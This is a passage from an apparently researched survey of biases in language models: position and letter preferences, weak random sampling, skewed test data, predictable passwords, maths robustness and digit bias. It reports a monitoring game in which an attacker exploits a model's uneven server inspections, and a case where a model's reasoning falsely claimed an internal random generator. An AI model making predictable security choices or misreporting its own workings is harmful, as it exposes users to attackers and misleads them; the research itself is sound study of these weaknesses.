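Some of the 50 paraphrases strengthened a preference, and others removed or reversed it. The most extreme was "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that comes first in the alphabet. The question can sensibly be read as asking about alphabetical order, so this paraphrase, which a language model wrote, isn't really equivalent to the original.

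The prompt "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also produced unusual results, for no obvious reason. Models seemed to favour the first option more when given a command than when asked a question. Their preferences were stronger when the prompt used words about deciding or judging ("single out", "endorse") than when it used words about taste or feeling ("resonates", "affinity").

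Wording also affected how consistent a model's choices were. Consistent choices fit a single ranking from best to worst. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking of numbers that contradicted the fewest choices. With "which one would you put first?", only 0.2% of choices contradicted that ranking. With "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", a third did, so that wording barely measures a preference.

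Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance in outcomes, depending on the model and kind of item, and most of the rest was noise. For Gemini 3 Flash, the differences between wordings on numbers and names were no larger than chance would produce.

### When a model ranks a list it wrote

People often ask a model to write a long list of ideas and then choose the best. Blumer and colleagues found that the way a model writes the list can affect its choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed cities in themed runs, such as one on the seasons (Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell) followed by one on nobility. When it later compared the cities in pairs, it favoured some themes under nearly every paraphrase. The themes of ancient cities, places from mythology and worlds from the video game *The Sims 4* did well, while medieval trades and chess did badly.

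Cities from earlier in the list won only 44% of the time, but this seems to reflect the order of the themes rather than a preference for later ideas. The medieval trades and chess names come before the three favoured themes, and within a theme the earlier city had, if anything, a slight advantage. Name length may also matter, since the models preferred shorter city names, and Rome and Troy are much shorter than Wainwright's Wheel. Blumer and colleagues checked that another model could recover similar themes from a shuffled list, but this doesn't separate the effect of theme from that of name length.

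### Is it the letter or the position?

Multiple-choice options usually have letters, which can make a preference for a letter hard to distinguish from a preference for a position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 questions with A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The system might favour the letter D or the last place in the list, and asking more questions won't reveal which as long as D always comes last.

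The solution is to change the labels and the order independently. Suppose there are two options, labelled B and C:

| Order of labels | A model that favours B picks | A model that favours first place picks |
|---|---|---|
| B, then C | the first option | the first option |
| C, then B | the second option | the first option |

Only the second row distinguishes the two preferences. The test must also swap the contents of the options, so that each appears equally often with each label and in each place. Any remaining tendency then can't be due to the contents. The same method works for A and first place, or for C and third place, with more arrangements.

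Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. GPT-4 chose the option labelled B over the one labelled C 74% of the time, and it chose whichever option came first 63% of the time. When B also came first, as it ordinarily would, GPT-4 chose B in 92% of cases.

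Replacing the letters with symbols made the position bias worse. GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time with letters and 73% with symbols. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found a similar effect when models write quizzes. Removing the letters made them put the correct answer first more often. Models seem to rely more on position when they don't have familiar labels.

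Studies of other models from this period found different favourites. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Llama models leaned towards the first of four options, and Claude 3 Haiku towards the third and fourth. *GYROval* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still in dispute. These results come from old models, and there is little reason to expect a new one to share their favourites.

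### What recent models do

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and compared each model's accuracy across the four placements. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst placements, in percentage points, with the models' built-in reasoning modes off.

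| Model | English, direct answer | English, told to think step by step | Chinese, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of this bias. This broadly holds for models told to think step by step, but when both answer directly, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 is one of the steadiest models in English but has the largest gap in the table in Chinese, so a check in one language can't be relied on for another.

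Thinking step by step reduces the bias more reliably than increasing model size does. Li and colleagues call reasoning models "nearly immune", but their evidence for multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. They also always kept the letters in order from A to D, so we can't tell from their results whether the remaining bias comes from the letter or the position.

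A tally of letters can also hide how often the order of the options changes a model's answer. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions four times, with the options rotated so that each one appears once under each letter. A model that picks the same option every time will give each letter once per question. The first model does this on 80 questions and answers A every time on the other 20, so its answers are 40% A and 20% each for B, C and D. The second model does it on only 40 questions. On the other 60, half of its answers are A and the rest are spread evenly across B, C and D. Its tally is the same as the first model's, although the order changes its choice on three times as many questions.

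*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that this works in general. With balanced rotations, the unevenness of the tally (its standard deviation across letters) is exactly the share of questions where the choice changes, multiplied by the unevenness of the answers to those questions. The paper measures both factors in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models changed their choice much less often (rank correlation −0.95), and changes were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options were close in probability. The unevenness of the answers to those questions followed the model's general preference for certain letters.

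So the order mostly decides the answer when the model has little other basis for choosing. This may be why reasoning helps on MMLU, where there is a correct answer to find. It doesn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 would follow the order for baby names but not for cities.

The two factors need different corrections. Dividing out a model's preference for each letter spread its choices more evenly across the letters but left the number of changed choices almost the same. Asking each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then combining the probabilities, reduced the changes. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time by 6.2 points.

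Some of the letter preference comes from training. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with two options and tested them on questions with ten. These models chose A and B too often, while models trained on ten options spread their answers more evenly. Reward models, which score a model's responses during preference training, also have position biases. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all but one of the reward models tested favoured the first option over the last, and they could well pass this bias on to the models they help train.

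### Overused words and recurring characters

When models write freely, they favour certain words, the best-known being "delve". Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts with those predicted from earlier years. In 2024 "delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. From the excess of such words, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. The method can't distinguish a model's use of a word from that of a person who picked it up by reading model prose.

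Stories written by chatbots often include characters called Elara, frequently with the surname Voss, and scientists called Sarah Chen. Elara starts with a vowel and is mostly vowels, so it fits the preference that Blumer and colleagues measured. Sarah Chen doesn't fit it, however, and inventing a name is a different task from choosing between two. Instruction tuning, which narrows models' choice of numbers, may well narrow their choice of names too.

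Most of these habits have no obvious use. "Delves into" adds no meaning that "examines" lacks, and a name that suits one story becomes distracting by the hundredth. The preference for fashionable baby names is an exception, because a parent who asks for help may want a name that sounds current.

### Programming languages, libraries and tools

Whether a model's default is useful matters more in software, where it can end up in a working product. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, mostly from 2024, coding tasks that didn't specify a language or a library (a package of ready-made code). On standard programming tasks, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of problems. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt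 told the models to use some outside library, which must have encouraged this, but Twist and colleagues saw similar preferences when they varied that instruction.

Such defaults make sense because Python is easy to read and a popular library is more likely to work and be maintained. Twist and colleagues tested whether the models would abandon Python when it was a poor fit. They asked for the initial code for five projects that needed speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for this kind of work.

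They also asked the models to list the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. This is the best evidence that habit plays a part, since the models often ranked another language above the one they used most.

Newer coding agents seem more likely to choose tools that suit the project. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports 810 responses from Claude Fable 5 to requests like "add caching" (storing results for reuse) in four sample projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own cache and often chose Redis, a popular product. Fable wrote its own 57% of the time. In one case it wrote that the project ran as a single process and had no Redis, so a small cache in memory was enough, and Redis could replace it later. That's a sound reason, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced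 the choice. Fable also often chose newer tools over established ones. For example, it picked the database library Drizzle 13 times and the older Prisma once.

Fable and Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month, agreed 95% of the time on whether to write the code themselves or use a product, but only 80% of the time on which tool to use. When asked for a service to switch features on and off, Fable chose PostHog all nine times, while Opus chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once. The decision to build or buy seems to depend on the project, while the choice of brand looks more arbitrary. Amplifying sells this kind of test to toolmakers, so it has an interest in showing that models' brand choices can change.

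In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the tools interchangeable, which removed most of the good reasons to prefer one. They collected ten groups of five online services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of the five could handle. Seven models chose a service for every request, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. The total variation distance from an even split between services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, where the maximum for five options is 0.8. The same measure for list positions ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Models generally relied on position when no service stood out, much as they do with multiple-choice questions.

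The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the request. This is a reasonable way to choose a service when the model is given only descriptions, but it lets a provider attract more business by rewriting its description without improving the service. Even so, the features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service.

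Familiarity explains some of the remaining preference. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of one service's description, and that service's share of the choices in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The service had not improved, so the increase can't reflect usefulness. But it was still chosen less than its fair share of 20%, which suggests that whatever had made the model avoid the service outweighed repeated exposure to its name.

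## Can a model produce random numbers or varied test data on request?

When a user asks for any number from 1 to 10, a model that always answers 7 still does what the user asked. Sampling from a stated distribution is harder. If a prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B the other 30%, either answer is acceptable in a single call, but a model that gives A in all of 1,000 separate calls has failed. Simulations, randomised quizzes and invented customer records depend on getting such proportions right.

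Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, ran an early test on LLaMA base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They showed each model a numbered list headed as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, with up to ten entries filled in, and computed the probability of every possible next entry. They also let the models continue the list, ten numbers at a time. Numbers drawn separately were generally spread more evenly than numbers drawn in sequence. The two largest models came close to an even spread with a single example in the prompt. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest model, followed the format better but spread its numbers less evenly.

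More examples usually helped, even when they contradicted the prompt. In one test, the prompt asked for 75% zeros, but the examples came from a source that produced 75% ones. The error still fell as the number of examples grew, so the models can't have been learning the proportions from them.

### One long reply or a thousand short ones

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) got the opposite result with newer models. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from 15 distributions, from a weighted coin and the bell curve to less familiar ones with long tails. Each model wrote 1,000 values in one reply, and then one value in each of 1,000 separate requests. They checked whether the values fitted the target distribution using a statistical test that wrongly rejects about 1% of samples truly drawn from it.

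When the numbers came in one long reply, the median model passed on 1 of the 15 distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on 6. When they came from separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. The exception, Llama 4 Scout, passed only on the weighted coin, where 70% of the answers were supposed to be 1. Seven of the other models missed that share by about 30 percentage points, roughly as much as a model would by answering 1 every time.

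The two methods give different results because the model's input differs. Separate requests all contain the same prompt, so the model computes the same probabilities each time, and taking more samples reduces the noise but not the bias. In a long reply, each value becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that has just written several high numbers can follow them with a low one. But when Zhao and colleagues tested two models on increasingly long replies, the fit got worse beyond about 1,000 values.

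A list can also pass such a test without being random, because the test measures only proportions, not order. The digits 0 to 9, written in order a hundred times, would pass easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a similar list when Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked it for 1,024 digits in one reply. The sequence repeated every ten values. Models also often wrote the wrong number of values, and the first value in each reply had its own bias.

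The results probably differ from those of the 2023 study because the models differ. Base models have fairly mild preferences, so their separate draws are close to even, and the small models of 2023 tended to get stuck when they continued their own lists. Renda and colleagues expected that a stronger model with poor separate draws might do better when drawing in sequence.

### What reordering, temperature and reasoning change

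For their main tests, Gu and colleagues made 1,024 independent calls per distribution and applied goodness-of-fit tests. For a choice between options, the test squares the difference between each option's observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. The p-value is the probability that a source following the distribution exactly would produce a total at least that large. For digits from 0 to 9, Gemini 3 Pro's p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. That rules out chance as the explanation, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias, since even a slight bias gives a tiny p-value if the sample is large enough.

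Some of the bias depends on the order of the options. When the prompt listed the options as left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up". When it listed them as up, down, left, right and fire, they favoured "left" and "right". The favoured options were near the middle of the list both times, so this looks like position bias rather than a preference for a direction.

Changing the temperature didn't fix the problem. Gu and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 2 on Qwen3 models, and none produced an acceptable fit. Higher temperatures flattened the distribution somewhat, but even at 10 the samples failed the test, and by then the models often broke the answer format or wrote extremely large numbers.

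Reasoning didn't fix this bias either. Models usually described the target distribution correctly but still gave a favoured answer. In one case, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a claim that its internal random number generator had produced a 3. The model has no such generator, and it then answered 8. Qwen3-8B did worse with reasoning turned off, answering 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

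### Guarding four servers

Gu and colleagues also built a game to show how such a bias can do harm. A model guards four servers, A to D, and inspects one on each request. An attacker watches which servers the model inspects and then attacks one. The attack fails if the model is inspecting that server at the time and succeeds otherwise.

The attacker does best by targeting the server the model inspects least, so the attacker's success rate is 1 minus the smallest of the four inspection probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/4. The model's best policy is therefore to inspect every server equally often, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. The prompt told the models to give each server an equal probability, so they didn't have to work this out.

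Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose A 0.2% of the time, B 29.7%, C 70.0% and D 0.1%, so an attacker who targets D succeeds 99.9% of the time. The attacker's success rate is also 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it is 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash. The chi-square statistic for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices is about 1,345. If the four options were equally likely, it would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

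Each call was independent, so the model had no record that it had been neglecting D. A real patrol agent would probably keep a log, which might help it cover all four servers. But avoiding the servers it had just inspected would also make its choices predictable to anyone watching.

### Why describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, its answer switched to B, so the instruction only determined which option the model gave every time. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Over five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.52 for sampling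 and 0.03 for describing. The 0.03 is less impressive because the prompt states the proportions and the model can copy them.

To describe a distribution correctly, a model only has to make the right text, such as "0.70", the most probable output. To sample from it, the model has to give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the decoder then picks between them. The scores for the two tokens must therefore differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top two scores differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one.

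Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for the same reason. Reducing a difference of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and the maximum for GPT-4o is 2. A temperature that high would also even out the probabilities in every other choice the model makes, including choices between sensible words and nonsense. Gu and colleagues point out that longer answers add another difficulty. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model has to place the right probabilities on a later one.

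A forum post, *Training Language Models for Controlled Stochasticity*, attributes the problem to training that gives models no incentive to spread probability beyond the most likely tokens. This explanation fits the later stages of training but not the first, since learning to predict the next token is very close to learning to sample. Jang and colleagues' measurements support this distinction. In the OLMo 2 family, the average TV was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training doesn't necessarily raise TV. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the Qwen2.5 base model and was then trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

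Models do much better when the prompt supplies a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and asked it to choose evenly among seven colours. It multiplied the number by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4, and took the colour at that position counting from zero, which was purple. Once the random number is in the prompt, there is one correct answer, and finding it is the kind of task that training rewards. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion passed the harder test for a bell curve. When the models made up the starting number themselves, they chose some numbers more often than others, and the bias came back.

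### Test data with too little variety

People who need test data often ask a model to invent it, and the records may look fine one at a time. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, using a separate request for every description. The prompt specified the proportions for gender and ethnicity, a bell curve for height with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and an equal share for each of seven coat colours. Four of the models gave these results:

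| | Requested | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| Hispanic people | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Green coats | 14.3% | 54% | 96% | 55% | 29% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm | 3.9 cm |

The errors in the heights would be easy to overlook because the averages were only a few centimetres too high. But 1,000 records with the requested spread should include about 23 people over 189 cm, enough to expose a program that fails for people that tall. A bell curve with GPT-4o's average of 172.7 cm and standard deviation of 3.0 cm would include practically none, so the program would pass its test. Asking for one attribute at a time didn't solve the problem. Of 20 such tests on five models, only DeepSeek's split between men and women fitted the target.

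Giving the model a character to play doesn't guarantee varied answers either. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as invented people, it gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

Models also place correct answers unevenly when they write quizzes. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models asked to write a multiple-choice question tended to make C the correct answer. They hadn't asked for an even spread, but Zhao and colleagues did, and all six of their models still failed to produce one. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of 1,000 medical questions and at A in 4.5%, while GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8%. A student who knew no medicine could pass many of GPT-OSS-120B's quizzes by always choosing C. If researchers use a quiz like this to test another model, one that tends to choose the same letter will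 look more knowledgeable than it is.

### Passwords that only look random

Predictability is most obviously harmful in passwords. *Vibe Password Generation*, a report by the security company Irregular, includes 50 passwords that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in separate conversations (covered in Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, February 2026). There were only 30 distinct passwords among them, and one, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times.

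None of the 50 passwords repeated a character. A random 16-character password drawn from 70 characters has no repeats only about one time in six, so 50 in a row is practically impossible by chance. Repeated characters may look less random, as round numbers do.

Each bit of password strength doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random password of this length has about 98 bits. Irregular used the frequency of each character at each position to estimate that Claude's had about 27, few enough to guess in seconds. Even that estimate seems too high, because it largely ignores how strongly one character predicts the next. An attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1, the maximum for Claude, didn't help much, and that password still came up twice in ten attempts.

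Coding agents can avoid the problem by running a proper password generator, but they don't always do so. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, and wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. An agent that sets up a database needs a password even if nobody mentions one, so developers may never see which method it chose. daily.dev's *The Bot Left a Fingerprint* summarises a search of 34 million passwords in public code, which flagged about 28,000 as written by a model. That is less than 0.1%, and the count relies on a statistical classifier, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside tests.

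### Which remedies work

The safest remedy is to make the random choice outside the model. A researcher who needs descriptions of 1,000 varied people can use ordinary code to pick heights and coat colours at random, then put one combination in each prompt for the model to describe. This varies only the attributes the researcher thought to include, so the people may still share a few names and jobs.

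Letting the model write and run the code is less reliable. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models called the right function, but the environment running the code apparently started from the same state each time, so separate calls returned the same few numbers. Telling the model to seed the generator with the current time solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes didn't follow the instruction. Two calls at almost the same moment could still get related numbers. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that an attacker may be able to trick a model into revealing any password it has been given, so a password generator should store the password without showing it to the model.

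Putting a random number in the prompt works well if the model is large enough to do the arithmetic, but each sample then takes a page of reasoning. In a variant by Misaki and Akiba, the model first writes its own random string and bases its choice on that. The version in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) requires exactly 16 characters. A long string can carry more randomness than a single number, so this may improve on a direct request, but the model may repeat the same string, as it did with the passwords. If it writes the same string 36% of the time and always converts it in the same way, the final answer will also be the same at least 36% of the time. The method can also take many tokens, and *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) allows up to 2,048 for each sampled value.

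Keeping earlier samples in the prompt helps a model spread its choices evenly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its previous digits, it used each about equally often, although it tended to avoid recent ones. When it could see only the last digit, it mostly jumped between 7 and either 1 or 2. Bell curves remained difficult even with the full history. This method is better suited to quiz answers, where each letter should appear equally often, than to a contest with an opponent who can also see the history. It is also slow, because each request has to wait for the previous one.

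Another option is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, and let a program draw from the list. This would have worked almost perfectly for the simple proportions that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, but it works badly if the model can't calculate the probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that could correctly name the type of distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six types. The probabilities it wrote out still had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target.

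When nobody can list the possible answers in advance, rewording the request between calls adds variety. In five open-ended survey tasks on four models, Jang and colleagues found that rewording increased the variety of answers by about 1.4 bits on average, equivalent to 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation added almost nothing. More variety doesn't guarantee the right proportions, so rewording is better for finding unusual test cases than for imitating a population.

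Arabi and colleagues also tried training the model to match the target probabilities. During training, it answers the same prompt 64 times. The reward for each answer is twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other 63 answers. If A should appear 70% of the time but makes up 90% of the others, each A gets 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. Each B, which should appear 30% of the time but makes up only 10% of the others, gets +0.4. Training therefore makes A rarer and B more common until their shares match the targets.

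They compared this method with others on 100 targets from five types of distribution that the model had not been trained on. The error in the table is the method's TV minus the TV a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws.

| Method | Error | General knowledge test | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Several answers with probabilities | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
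| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training directly on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training with the reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The temperature row overstates how well that method works, because it uses the right answer to choose the setting for each target. Training directly on the probabilities makes the model noticeably worse at other things, while training with the reward does not. But even the reward leaves nearly two thirds of the error. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, it reduced the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target, whereas a line of ordinary code would get it right.

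## Do the particular numbers in a question change the answer?

Unlike a request for a random number, a maths problem has one right answer, which follows from its numbers by a rule. Changing the numbers should change the answer, but a model that knows the rule should be about as likely to get it right as before, as long as the new calculation is no harder. Models have often done worse after such changes, though early studies overstated the drop, partly because some of the new calculations were harder.

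### Changing the values in a word problem

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems, so a model may have seen the problems and their answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test, and ran 25 models on every version.

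One template, which Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) reprint in *LPDS*, asks how long a cook will take to peel and sauté some food. Here it is with two sets of values:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces peeled per minute | 6 | 7 |
| Pieces sautéed per batch | 30 | 35 |
| Minutes per batch | 10 | 17 |
| Pieces in total | 90 | 140 |
| Peeling time | 90 ÷ 6 = 15 | 140 ÷ 7 = 20 |
| Cooking time | 3 × 10 = 30 | 4 × 17 = 68 |
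| Answer | 45 minutes | 88 minutes |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the model's scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Gemma2-9B's best and worst test scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than really reasoning.

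The gaps between tests are weak evidence that the particular numbers matter. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 problems would differ by about 18 points through luck alone. The drop in scores from the original problems is better evidence, because most models showed it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper said that the range didn't increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues took the size of the numbers into account, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

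The other 12 models may also have been affected, since a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. But this result undermines a general claim about how language models reason, especially as the eight models seemed to fail for different reasons. The drop in phi-2 disappeared only when the model wrote a Python function and a computer did the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse on the new versions only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers explained little of the drop. Partial memory of the original problems is a plausible explanation for those two.

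### Familiar formulas and familiar answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected language models to do better on tasks and answers that are common in text, even when the task has a fixed rule, because the models learn by predicting text. They asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. It got 33% right with the first formula and none with the second. When they chose the inputs so that both formulas had the same correct answers, GPT-4 scored 44% with the first and zero with the second, so the familiarity of the answers can't explain the difference.

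Familiar answers also seemed to help. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that is much less common in text. In a larger test with a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

A year later, the same group tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did about equally well on the common and the rare formula, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning when the correct answer was unlikely text. Reasoning therefore removed the effect on the easier tasks, but not on those where the model still made many mistakes.

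### How newer models do

Reasoning models from 2025 lose little accuracy when the numbers in a grade-school problem change. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 21 small open models, many of them reasoning models, on ordinary grade-school problems and on GSM-Symbolic. The median drop in accuracy was 2.3 points, and two models did slightly better on GSM-Symbolic. Even this small drop is uncertain, because the ordinary problems weren't the 100 used to make the GSM-Symbolic templates.

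Reasoning made a larger difference when the problems were longer. Phi-4-mini scored 86.5% on GSM-Symbolic and 63.5% on a version that adds two steps to each problem. Its reasoning version scored 91.5% and 85.3% on the same two tests.

Handing the calculation to a computer doesn't always help. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model handled the changed names and numbers of GSM-Symbolic less well when it wrote code than when it reasoned in words, the opposite of what happened with phi-2. This model already did grade-school arithmetic reliably, so there were few arithmetic errors for code to prevent, and running the code couldn't fix an equation the model had set up wrong.

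Accuracy can fall further on harder problems. MATH-Perturb changes difficult competition problems in two ways, producing one version that can still be solved with the original method and another that requires a different method. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the first kind and 84% of the second. Only the first kind of change is arbitrary. A problem that needs a new method may be harder, so the ten-point difference may partly reflect difficulty rather than sensitivity to the numbers.

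Averages over random values can also hide bad cases. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the names and numbers most likely to make a model answer wrongly. They measured how far the model's internal state on each version of a problem was from its usual state when it got that problem right. A large distance predicted wrong answers well. They then changed one name or number at a time and kept the changes that increased the distance. Scores fell up to five times as much as with random values.

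The search could choose values that make the arithmetic harder, so the numbers it found may not be equivalent to the originals. It also gives little indication of how often users would encounter such numbers. But the results do mean that even if changing the numbers lowers average accuracy only slightly, a model may do much worse on a particular problem. The models tested were Llama, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models without built-in reasoning, and newer ones may be less affected.

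### Too many small digits

Some errors may come from the digits themselves. By Benford's law, the proportion of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the numbers in a large public collection of training text follow this pattern closely. They suspected that models learn the pattern and then write too many small digits when they calculate. This would be a different habit from the one models show when asked for a random number, where they almost never answer 1.

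To test this, they built a set of seven tasks, such as multiplying, solving equations and continuing sequences, in which each digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. An unbiased model would therefore use each digit about 10% of the time. All six open models they tested used small digits too often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's output, and 8 and 9 were much too rare.

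Shao and colleagues also recorded the first digit in each wrong answer that differed from the correct one. In Mistral-7B, these digits were skewed even more heavily towards small values and came close to Benford's law. This may reflect a digit bias, but wrong answers can also follow Benford's law without one. The results of multiplication tend to follow it, so a model that correctly multiplies the wrong numbers will often produce an answer that begins with 1. The test spreads digits evenly only across the correct answers, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

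A simpler task avoids this problem. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of numbers and asked it to double the last one, so it first had to identify that number. It did so more accurately when the number's digits were 1s and 2s than when they were 8s and 9s. In one case the list ended with 1.81 and 8.26, and the model took 1.81 to be the last number. Finding the end of a list is equally easy whatever the digits are, so this difference in accuracy is better evidence of a real bias.

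### What happens inside the models

To see where the preference for small digits arises, Shao and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. They picked cases where the model's prediction of the next digit was uncertain. The preference appeared mainly in the last layers. After a layer where 1 was as probable as 3 or 6, the probability of 1 rose fastest.

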